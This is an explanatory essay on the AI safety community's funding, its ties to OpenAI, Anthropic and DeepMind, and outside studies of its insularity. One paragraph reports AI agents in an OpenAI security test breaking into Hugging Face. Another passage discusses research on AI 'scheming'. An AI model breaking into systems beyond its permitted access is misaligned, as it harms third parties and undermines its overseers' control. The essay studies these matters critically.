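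Hoffman (2017) argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that Open Philanthropy was trading its reputation for a seat on OpenAI's board. Supporters had called the seat cheap because the $30 million grant was 3% of the billion dollars that OpenAI's backers had pledged. Hoffman replied that if OpenAI did not need the money, it must have wanted something else, most likely an endorsement from a funder that many effective altruists trusted. The grant was sixty times what MIRI had received the year before and, by his count, exceeded all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

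Commenters pointed out that OpenAI already had famous founders and could hire whom it liked, so it may not have needed anyone's approval. Hoffman was more worried that, a year later, donors and job-seekers might see OpenAI on Open Philanthropy's list of safety grants and assume that experts agreed it was safe. He offered no evidence that anyone had done so, but 80,000 Hours later had a similar argument over whether listing a job at OpenAI amounted to recommending the company.

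Another commenter noted that the billion dollars was only a pledge. OpenAI (2024) later reported that its non-profit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. If the total was roughly $135 million, the Open Philanthropy grant that paid for the seat made up about 22% of it. That is a much larger share than the seat's supporters believed, and the money may have mattered more to OpenAI than Hoffman supposed.

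One sceptic compared research like OpenAI's to drawing balls from an urn at $1 million a draw, with perhaps a 1% chance each time of an impressive result. On those invented odds, 105 draws give a 65% chance of at least one success, and the 30 more that the grant would buy raise it to 74%. Defenders of the grant reply that OpenAI would otherwise have raised the money from investors sooner. If so, the extra draws would have happened anyway, and refusing the grant might have led OpenAI to become a commercial company earlier.

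Open Philanthropy said it would ask whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to OpenAI's activities. No detailed public answer seems to exist. People sympathetic to the grant say that Karnofsky got OpenAI's leaders to spend more time on safety, but that confidentiality limits what anyone can describe. Later events show how little power a director may have. In November 2023, after Karnofsky had left the board, it tried to remove Altman because it no longer trusted him, and investors and employees forced it to back down within five days.

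### Anthropic and its first investors

Amodei joined OpenAI near its beginning and led the work on GPT-3, the language model it released in 2020. He thought Microsoft's $1 billion investment in 2019 was making OpenAI too commercial. According to Metz and colleagues, he and other researchers asked the board to push Altman out and left when it refused. Metz and colleagues attribute their account of the attempt to five unnamed people familiar with it. About fifteen engineers and scientists started Anthropic in 2021.

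Tallinn had met Amodei through MIRI. Tallinn had offered to pay for safety research at OpenAI and had regular meetings there, but never put money in. When he heard that Amodei was leaving, he contacted him at once, and he later led Anthropic's $124 million funding round. He was glad that a company would focus on safety, but he had doubts from the start and called the investment "proliferation", because a new competitor might make the others go faster.

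Tallinn did not join Anthropic's board. He wanted someone he trusted to represent his worries there, and suggested Luke Muehlhauser, who had run MIRI before moving to Open Philanthropy. Any influence Tallinn's money gave him soon had to compete with that of much larger investors. Within about two years of Anthropic's founding, Amazon and Google had agreed to invest $6 billion, nearly fifty times the size of the round he had led.

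By April 2023 Tallinn had concluded that his strategy of investing in AI companies had failed. Anthropic and the other laboratories he had funded had not signed the Future of Life Institute's letter asking for a six-month pause. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, said the company had a policy of not signing petitions. Tallinn still thought Anthropic was much more careful than any other laboratory he had seen, but he was no longer sure anyone should be doing such work. He now wanted governments to limit the computing power that companies could use to train a model.

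His position inside Anthropic had weakened further by 2026. He told the physicist Steve Hsu, on the podcast *Manifold*, that each investor had less of a voice as the board grew, and that events moved too fast to follow from outside the Bay Area. He approved of Anthropic's decision to delay the release of its powerful Mythos model but played no direct part in it. His experience is only one case, but it suggests that an early investor may struggle to keep steering a company once it has much richer backers.

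### Researchers who changed sides of the table

Several people who learned about alignment outside the companies later worked inside them, including Christiano from MIRI's workshops, Jan Leike from the Future of Humanity Institute and Nina Panickssery from MATS. Researchers inside a company can study its newest systems and may persuade the people building them to change something, but the company can decide what they publish. Some current and former DeepMind staff complained to Hodson that papers had to pass several layers of internal approval before submission. DeepMind was also worried about frightening the public about AGI, which would be especially likely to affect safety researchers who found something alarming.

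Charities struggle to match the pay and computing power that AI companies offer. DeepMind spent £200 million on staff in 2017, more than twenty times what the whole field of AI safety reportedly spent that year. Its founders and early employees also had to stay to collect some of their money from the Google deal. Few people left, although three AI engineers did in early 2019.

The number of alignment researchers now working inside the companies is unclear. The September 2025 tally put about one in fifteen of the field's technical safety researchers at Anthropic. Glass.ai's later count of company staff used a much wider definition, so subtracting one count from the other would not show how many researchers remain outside. Even a correct total would not show how many had moved from the older organisations, because some company researchers came straight from ordinary machine-learning departments.

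Employees who leave an AI company over safety can strengthen outside organisations with what they know about the company, and some will teach or test systems there. But they can also add another company to the race, as Amodei's group did when it left OpenAI and founded Anthropic.

### Fellowships that the companies run

The companies have begun to train newcomers themselves. The Anthropic Fellows Program takes people from outside the company, and its fellows worked with MATS fellows on the test of whether AI agents could steal cryptocurrency. Larkin cites a LessWrong guide from May 2026, which estimates that the programme accepts about 1.6% of more than 2,000 applicants, or about 32 people. By the guide's estimates, other selective full-time programmes accept 3–10%, and part-time online ones closer to 20%. These rates are second-hand, but they suggest that a place with a leading company is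 even harder to get than one at MATS.

OpenAI's programme is newer. It runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship*. Applicants needed references but no particular degree, and could come from social science or cybersecurity as well as computer science. Fellows receive a monthly stipend, computing support and mentoring from OpenAI staff. Each should produce something substantial by the end, such as a paper, dataset or benchmark.

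The priority topics include supervising AI agents, preventing serious misuse, ethics and privacy. A fellow could do useful work on these without studying whether a superintelligence would share human goals. The first cohort had not finished by November 2026, so it was too early to judge the results. The most informative results will be those that lead OpenAI to change a system, because a company can publish a good paper without changing its systems.

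Fellows get credits to use OpenAI's models through its API, the interface that outside programmers use, but no access to the company's internal systems. They can ask a model thousands of questions to look for dangerous answers, but they cannot examine how OpenAI trained it or check what happens in the company's own research. This protects OpenAI's secrets, but fellows who are worried about its training or internal research have to rely on what a mentor is willing to say.

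OpenAI runs the fellowship but offers fellows desks at Constellation, a non-profit in Berkeley that supports AI safety research. Fellows can also work remotely. Constellation has its own five-month programme, the Astra Fellowship, for people who want to move into AI safety full-time or start an organisation. It pays $8,400 a month, or $42,000 in total, and does not require experience in AI safety.

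A shared office lets OpenAI's fellows hear from people outside the company whom they might not meet at its headquarters. It has the same drawback as Trajan House in Oxford, and some fellows may hope to work for the companies they ought to criticise.

MATS has started a residency for researchers who want more independence. It lasts 6 to 24 months, pays $155,000 to $285,000 a year and takes up to 30 people annually. Residents follow their own research plans, with advisers from government institutes, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. This salary makes it easier for researchers to stay outside the companies, though there are very few places.

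### Did the early organisations speed up the race?

Some members of the rationalist community now think that Yudkowsky's warnings made matters worse by interesting so many people in AI. The history of the three companies partly supports this charge. Hassabis alarmed Musk about AI, and Musk invested in DeepMind. Musk later helped to start OpenAI as a rival to Google because he distrusted how Google was handling AI. Amodei's group then left OpenAI to found Anthropic because they distrusted OpenAI's handling of it.

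The early organisations probably made more difference to DeepMind than to OpenAI or Anthropic. Few investors were interested in AGI in 2010, and an introduction from Yudkowsky led to 70% of the money DeepMind raised. Hassabis was so determined to meet Thiel that he might have managed it without Yudkowsky, but the Summit at least made it easier.

By 2012 large companies needed no encouragement to invest in AI. That year Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students showed that a neural network could recognise common objects with surprising accuracy, then auctioned their services. Baidu, Microsoft and Google bid against one another, and Hinton stopped the auction at $44 million because he wanted to work for Google. *Book review*, a LessWrong post on Mallaby's history, reports that Thiel stopped investing in DeepMind late that year because it had become too expensive and too mainstream. DeepMind may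 have got an early start from people who discussed superintelligence, but large companies would soon have been spending heavily on AI anyway. Even if DeepMind did start earlier, that does not show that the whole technology arrived earlier by the same amount.

The same defence is less convincing for what the researchers did after joining the labs. Amodei led the development of GPT-3, and Leike helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback. Their work made AI more useful and more attractive to investors. Google and others were also developing language models, so someone else would probably have taken these steps eventually. It is much harder to say whether that would have taken six more months or several more years, and people worried about AI risk wanted those extra years.

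Defenders also argue that the companies are safer because people who understand the danger helped to build them. One defender suggested that without such people, the leading systems might have come from finance or from technology companies with no interest in the risk. DeepMind's negotiations with Facebook are a small example, since its founders demanded safeguards that Facebook refused. Tallinn also said that Anthropic could have released its chatbot, Claude, much earlier but waited because of safety concerns.

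That delay did not slow its competitors. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and Google rushed to release its own chatbot. Tallinn told Hsu that competition had left AI companies with little free will, because each had to release its best model quickly to attract customers and investors. He considered the delay of Mythos the first serious exception and hoped it would take some pressure off other companies.

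He also estimated that the world was spending about $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure and at most $1 billion on safety. Manifund forecast $1.85 billion in donations for 2026, which would still leave infrastructure spending more than 500 times higher. These totals are rough and cover different things, but they make it unlikely that donors concerned about safety are paying for much of the race today. Any large effect they had on its speed would have come earlier, when a few million dollars could keep a laboratory going.

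Outsiders can rarely see whether safety staff have changed a company's decisions, but companies sometimes let them investigate an incident. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems, and Redwood Research published reports on the incident in August. The attack is evidence that employing safety researchers is not enough to keep a company's systems under control. OpenAI deserves credit for letting outside researchers examine a serious failure, but future investigations will still depend on a company's willingness to share its records.

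## Studies and criticism of the network as a whole

Staff, funders, alumni and former members have supplied most of the evidence about these organisations. Since 2022, outside scholars have also studied how the community spreads its ideas and whom its researchers publish with. Some of these scholars, including some of the community's strongest critics, come from AI ethics, which studies harms such as biased hiring software and wrongful arrests based on face recognition.

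### How the community spreads its ideas

Shazeda Ahmed first noticed the community as a graduate student at Berkeley, where she kept meeting its members at AI events. She and four colleagues at Princeton began to study it in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund was giving it large sums. Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, names the others as Klaudia Jaźwińska, Amy Winecoff, Archana Ahlawat and Mona Wang. Their paper, "Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety", appeared in the journal *First Monday* in 2024.

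An epistemic culture is the set of practices by which a community decides what counts as knowledge and whom to trust. Ahmed and colleagues asked which practices kept this one going, and examined four:

- career advice and web forums, where newcomers meet the ideas and one another
- forecasts about AI
- research papers on AI safety
- prize competitions for work on the community's questions

The paper concludes that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one community, whose recruitment and research reinforce each other. It opens with an imagined student who reads *Superintelligence* in a student group, takes a job building language models and reads safety papers on the forums in her spare time. She may then start writing such papers herself, which the next student will read.

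In a podcast interview, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), Ahmed said that some computer science professors used Future Fund money to buy time away from teaching and thought of it as an ordinary grant. Ahmed worried that they had not asked what ideas the money was meant to promote. Open Philanthropy had the opposite worry about the Future of Life Institute's grants, that professors would take the money and carry on as before.

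The study explains how the community's activities fit together. It deliberately doesn't cover other communities, so it can't show that AI safety is more closed than AI ethics or any other young field. The special issue it appeared in also had an unusual review process. Jenna Burrell, one of the editors, told Hendrix that the contributors had reviewed one another's work. Earlier reviewers elsewhere had found some of the papers too negative or too sweeping, so these critics of an insular community had also turned to sympathetic reviewers when they had trouble publishing.

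Ahmed has made broader claims in interviews. The notes to *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed* describe a community that sustains itself through a "spiral of reproduced urgency", with much of its thinking rooted in American hostility to China. Rivalry with China may help to explain why politicians in Washington listen to the community, but the community began with other concerns. Yudkowsky's early essays were about machines, and Sam Altman's 2015 proposal for a new laboratory was about building advanced AI before Google did.

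The paper drew little argument on LessWrong. When someone posted the abstract and introduction there, one reader complained that the main point was hard to find and another wanted better formatting, but neither discussed whether the paper was right. Two comments can't show what the community thought, but they fit Ahmed's description of people who seldom engage with outside critics.

### Who publishes with whom

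Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured one kind of insularity, the separation between AI safety and AI ethics research. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and searched them for 114 terms typical of safety research and 102 typical of ethics research. They then used a language model to remove papers that did not fit, leaving 6,442. They called a paper "pure" if all its matching terms came from one field, which gave 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers and 609 mixed ones. They classified authors the same way and kept the 4,564 who had at least two papers.

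Their main finding is that 83.1% of collaborations took place within one field. Their percentages imply that for every 100 links between a safety author and an ethics author, there were about 277 between two safety authors and 214 between two ethics authors:

- For safety authors, 277 ÷ (277 + 100) = 73.5% of links were within the field.
- For ethics authors, 214 ÷ (214 + 100) = 68.2% were.
- Overall, (277 + 214) ÷ (277 + 214 + 100) = 83.1% were.

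The overall figure is higher than either of the others because a link between the fields is counted under both safety and ethics in the first two lines but only once in the third. If these authors had chosen collaborators at random, about half the links would have been within one field, so chance does not explain the separation.

However, these percentages fit together exactly only if the count leaves out the 2,328 authors, 51% of the network, who used terms from both fields. The study therefore shows that specialists in one field seldom write with specialists in the other, but not that four-fifths of all collaborations in the network stay within one field.

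Roytburg and Miller also argue that a few people connect the two fields. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics, but the figure was still 52.9% when the researchers shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few prolific authors who connect others regardless of subject. Better evidence of a divide is that only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were within five co-authorship steps of each other, compared with 21.5% after shuffling.

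The conferences also give an incomplete picture of the organisations founded to work on AI risk. The sample excludes forum posts and company reports, where much of their work appears. It also includes people who study topics such as how systems cope with unfamiliar data and who may never have heard of MIRI.

### What the two fields study

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, 2026) compared what the fields of AI ethics and AI safety write about. They took 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences. They knew of no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to AI safety, so they assembled 1,780 safety papers from an earlier review and from the websites of 35 laboratories and other groups, including MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, GovAI and OpenAI. This sample covers the network better than the conference study did, though it also excludes blog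 posts.

They compared the vocabulary of titles and abstracts, and one of them then sorted every paper by the risks it discussed. Only the ethics papers contained much discussion of AI's environmental effects, the use of algorithms to manage workers, or people's ability to appeal against automated decisions. Almost all the discussion of machines that improve themselves or collude with one another, and of outsiders who tamper with the rewards a machine learns from, was in safety papers.

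Ethics and safety researchers both worried about systems that nobody can explain, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use, but they often wanted different things from the same research. An ethics researcher might want an explanation that lets a rejected loan applicant challenge the decision, while a safety researcher might want to find out whether a model is hiding something.

The safety and ethics papers became more alike over time, mainly because safety papers moved closer to the average ethics paper. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may have made everyone's prose more similar. Both fields have also been able to write about the same new technology since chatbots became popular, so their abstracts could have become more similar without anyone changing their mind.

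They describe four ways the fields deal with each other: trying to discredit the other side, refusing to discuss the disagreement, sharing a conference without really talking, and looking for problems to work on together while admitting what still divides them. They recommend the last. Their map shows many candidates for joint work, but it can't show whether the researchers would want to do it.

### What researchers say about each other's methods

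For *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. They asked about research with human subjects, such as interviews and experiments, which is common in AI ethics but rarer in AI safety. They recruited mainly through a conference meant to bring the two fields together, so their participants were probably more open to other methods than most researchers.

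Participants rated methods for studying four risks, from the loss of human skills to human extinction. For a serious risk that is already present, "sociotechnical" researchers, who study AI together with the people and institutions around it, rated methods involving people 0.74 points more useful than alternatives such as automated tests. Technical researchers' estimated preference for methods involving people was 0.42 points for the same kind of risk, and only 0.09 for a serious future risk. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from the problems themselves, since researchers can't experiment on people to find out whether a superintelligence would cause human extinction.

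Cost also mattered. One participant lost a grant and had to abandon a $300,000 study, while another estimated that a typical computational paper costs under $1,000. That difference gives young researchers who need publications a reason to choose computational work, whatever community they belong to.

Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less often than the other participants, but 77 of the 93 participants identified with more than one research area. This finding and the large group of mixed authors in the conference study both suggest that many people already do some work in both fields.

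### Forums and trust in place of peer review

For years, most academics dismissed alignment as a fringe subject, so early researchers had little to lose by publishing elsewhere. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, they could get detailed comments on LessWrong within days, and non-profits gave them freedom to choose their topics and more money than many university laboratories. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research pointed out that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he compared to three years in other fields.

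The organisations also gained colleagues who already knew and trusted one another. Alex Altair, who was choosing people for a small research team, said it was much easier to take on someone he knew than to vet a stranger. The same preference makes the field harder for strangers to enter. Even a researcher with a job in alignment has to win "significant trust" from the AI Alignment Forum's members to join it.

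David Krueger, a machine-learning academic, asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual places. They said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they did not know how to write machine-learning papers, and that they were too busy. The first answer is the most worrying, because the person who could spot a mistake may be someone the author has never met.

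Researchers who study language have complained that newcomers to interpretability, the study of how models work inside, waste effort by repeatedly rediscovering existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream conferences. Nobody has counted how often this happens. Transformer, which reported the complaint, had little reason to exaggerate it, because its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also pays for much of the network.

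Defenders can reply that peer review in computer science works poorly. Reviewers are unpaid and overworked, and a leading conference has condemned those who hand the job to ChatGPT. Machine-learning researchers of all kinds now post their papers before review. Safety researchers also use peer review more than the criticism suggests, since the conference study found nearly 3,000 pure safety papers.

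The field needs criticism from people who don't depend on it, and journals are only one way to get it. Few forum posts get this kind of attention, but Open Philanthropy asked an outside expert to assess MIRI's work on logical induction, and the assessment changed the size of its next grant.

Researchers who move to a company may face more control and less scrutiny. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff closely reviewed papers before publication and commented mostly on how the work would look. He said this affected which projects people were willing to start. Another former OpenAI researcher said that claims about AI's benefits had to meet a much lower standard than claims about its dangers.

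### Similar people with similar beliefs

In the Overthink podcast episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed said, without giving proportions, that recruits mostly came from computer science, engineering, statistics, mathematics, physics and philosophy. She said they tended to read the same books, including *Superintelligence* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*.

Of the participants in Bo and colleagues' study, 47.3% were in North America and 44.1% in Europe, leaving fewer than one in ten elsewhere. 67.8% had a doctorate or were working towards one. The sample combines safety and ethics researchers, most of whom worked at universities, so these figures show that research on AI's harms is concentrated in rich countries, but not that the safety community is more concentrated there than related fields. On gender, the study has one interviewee's account. She wanted colleagues to accept her as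 a theorist, and avoided studies with human subjects because she expected people to dismiss such studies as women's work.

Similar beliefs among researchers threaten the research more directly than similar backgrounds do. Transformer quotes a paper on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. The paper compares today's research on scheming to attempts fifty years ago to teach apes language, when researchers read too much into the animals' behaviour. It points out that a small, overlapping group of authors makes most of the claims about scheming, and that people who already fear rogue AI may see it too easily. It calls for more rigorous experiments, but does not argue that the risk is imaginary.

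Some of the organisations' own practices support this worry. MATS gives applicants points for ranking risks the same way as a reference list, and Anders Sandberg admitted that people at the Future of Humanity Institute came to share a picture of the world that needed more challenge. The interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a study published by FAR.AI, asked people in the field what mistakes their community had made. The interviewer also asked them not to defer to others' opinions, which suggests that deference was a familiar problem.

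The philosopher Émile P. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru have made the most sweeping version of this criticism. They use the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians and singularitarians appear early in the history of AI safety, on the mailing list of the 1990s and in the name of the Singularity Institute. Cosmists hope that people will spread through space and merge with technology. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements form one bundle with roots in eugenics. (Torres also found Nick Bostrom's 1996 email.)

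Torres, who spent ten years in these movements and worked on AI safety, set out the causal part of the argument to Hendrix:

1. Profit explains why Google and Microsoft pay for AI, but not why anyone founded companies to build AGI.
2. DeepMind's founders learned to see superintelligence as the most important event in history through these movements, and OpenAI and Anthropic came under similar influences.
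3. The same movements produced AI safety as a field.
4. Without them, almost nobody would now be talking about AGI.

DeepMind's history supports the second step better than any other company's, since its founders reached their first large investor through Yudkowsky and the Singularity Summit. The last step is much harder to defend, because I. J. Good's idea of an "intelligence explosion" is older than most of these movements, and large companies were already competing for AI researchers by 2012. The weaker claim that the movements brought the first AGI companies forward by some years may be true.

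The bundle also groups together people who want opposite things. Peter Thiel worried that the singularity would come too late, while MIRI now wants governments to stop anyone from building a superintelligence. A shared history can explain why these people read the same essays, but it says little about what they think should happen next. The origin of a belief also doesn't show whether it is false. Someone with no interest in living forever could still worry about losing control of a powerful machine.

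Burrell instead suggested that engineers return to building AI for particular jobs, such as diagnosing a disease, because these systems are easier to understand and control. Many safety researchers would agree that they are safer. Eric Drexler, at the Future of Humanity Institute, made a related case for limited AI services.

### Attention drawn from present harms

Critics in AI ethics argue that talk of extinction takes money, talent and public attention away from people AI already harms. Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument. It appeals most to those who think extinction is unlikely, but it doesn't depend on that belief. If a legislator has time for only one AI bill, a bill about future catastrophes may replace one about discrimination in housing.

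The best evidence of an imbalance concerns money and status. A participant in Bo and colleagues' study said that even a conference meant for both fields reflected AI safety more, because "the safety groups have money and presence". But a difference in funding does not show that one field took money from the other. Open Philanthropy grew out of a search for cost-effective charities, so if it had never become interested in AI, its money might have gone to malaria nets rather than to research on biased software. The argument that one field takes from the other is more plausible for newspaper space and parliamentary time, which are more limited.

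Slightly more pure ethics papers than pure safety papers appeared at the conferences between 2020 and 2025, though nobody knows how many ethics papers there would have been without the interest in catastrophic risk. Both fields may have gained from the attention that ChatGPT brought to AI.

It is also hard to say how much safety research ignores present harms. Roytburg and Miller complain that major international reports on AI safety have largely neglected bias and fairness. Yet the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025, which Roytburg and Miller cite, asked for better records of the harm from deepfakes, which already affect people, and for experiments on manipulation by AI, according to Bo and colleagues. The report may have overlooked the harms that most concern AI ethics researchers without focusing only on extinction.

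Part of the dispute is over what counts as AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss the simple view that a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. On that view, testing hiring software for racial bias is AI safety work. They argue that people in the field often talk and act as if the term covered less. A wider definition would make it harder to treat the two fields as rivals, but funders would still have to decide how much to spend on each.

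Safety researchers complain in turn that ethics researchers ask for justice or inclusion without explaining what an engineer should change. This is sometimes fair, but some harms need a remedy outside the software. For example, a person wrongly arrested after a face-recognition error may need a lawyer.

### Funded staff in government

Fellowships have placed people in governments as well as companies. Jade Leung went from the Future of Humanity Institute's governance team to advising the British prime minister. Transformer reports that Paul Christiano, who attended MIRI's first workshop, became head of safety at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. Governments need the few people who understand advanced AI, but voters may reasonably ask who trained and paid them.

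Jacob Metcalf, who edited the *First Monday* special issue with Burrell, told Hendrix that effective altruist and longtermist non-profits spend $10 million a year on fellowships in the US Congress. He asked how much room this left for other views. He gave no source for the figure, and the amount spent does not show what the fellows advised or whether anyone listened.

Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* goes further and describes the community's culture as driving much of today's research and policymaking. It relies on Ahmed and colleagues for this, so it doesn't independently support their view. Ahmed told Overthink that the community had built its own charities, think tanks and polling organisations to reach politicians and journalists. She thought the community was using those institutions as they were designed to work, rather than distorting them, so her criticism is partly of American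 politics in general.

The AI safety community's political efforts have had mixed results. In May 2024, a group of US senators published a plan for AI that focused on innovation but included a section on safeguarding against AI risks. In *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, Frazier (2024) took the section as a sign of the community's political influence. The section was a modest achievement, however, and later that year California's governor vetoed a bill that the Center for AI Safety had campaigned for.

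Anyone could test the criticism more directly by listing the fellows, the offices where they worked and the bills they handled, then comparing those bills with similar ones from offices without a fellow. Disclosure would help even without such a study, because a senator who knows that an adviser is paid by a charity with views on a bill can also consult someone else.

### A proposed code for research

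*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a code of eight principles to remedy weak scrutiny without depending on journals. Each paper is scored 0, 1 or 2 on how well it meets each principle. Under the code, researchers should publish their plan before an experiment, report failures as well as successes, and claim no more than their evidence supports. At least one independent team should try to disprove any major claim about safety. The code is meant to let outsiders check the reasons given for calling an AI system safe, but it does not certify that the system is safe.

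Navaie tried out some of the criteria on ten alignment papers:

| Practice | Papers that followed it |
|---|---|
| Discussed remaining risks or uncertainty | 9 |
| Reported worst cases or deliberate attacks | 4 |
| Met the standard for openness | 1 |
| Met the standard for complete reporting | 1 |
| Cited an independent check of the main claim | 0 |

Ten papers is a small sample, and Navaie scored them alone, but the last result, that none had an independent check, is still informative. If a quarter of all alignment papers had one, ten papers chosen at random would all lack one only about 6% of the time. Independent checks are also uncommon in mainstream machine learning, so the table does not show that alignment researchers are less careful than others in the field. Navaie argues that they should be more careful, because a false assurance of safety could do far more damage than an exaggerated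 test score.

The code allows researchers to withhold dangerous details if they list what they omit, explain why, offer some route to access and set conditions for reconsidering. MIRI could have followed a similar rule when it stopped publishing much of its work in 2018, so that outsiders would at least have known what kind of material it was withholding.

The code is still at an early stage. Navaie has also scored eight influential papers, with a second person checking three of them, and is extending the first sample to at least thirty. One obstacle to adoption, which Navaie discusses, is that a team that pays for independent checks will publish more slowly than rivals that do not. A large funder such as Coefficient Giving could reduce that disadvantage by paying for the checks and requiring them of everyone it supports.
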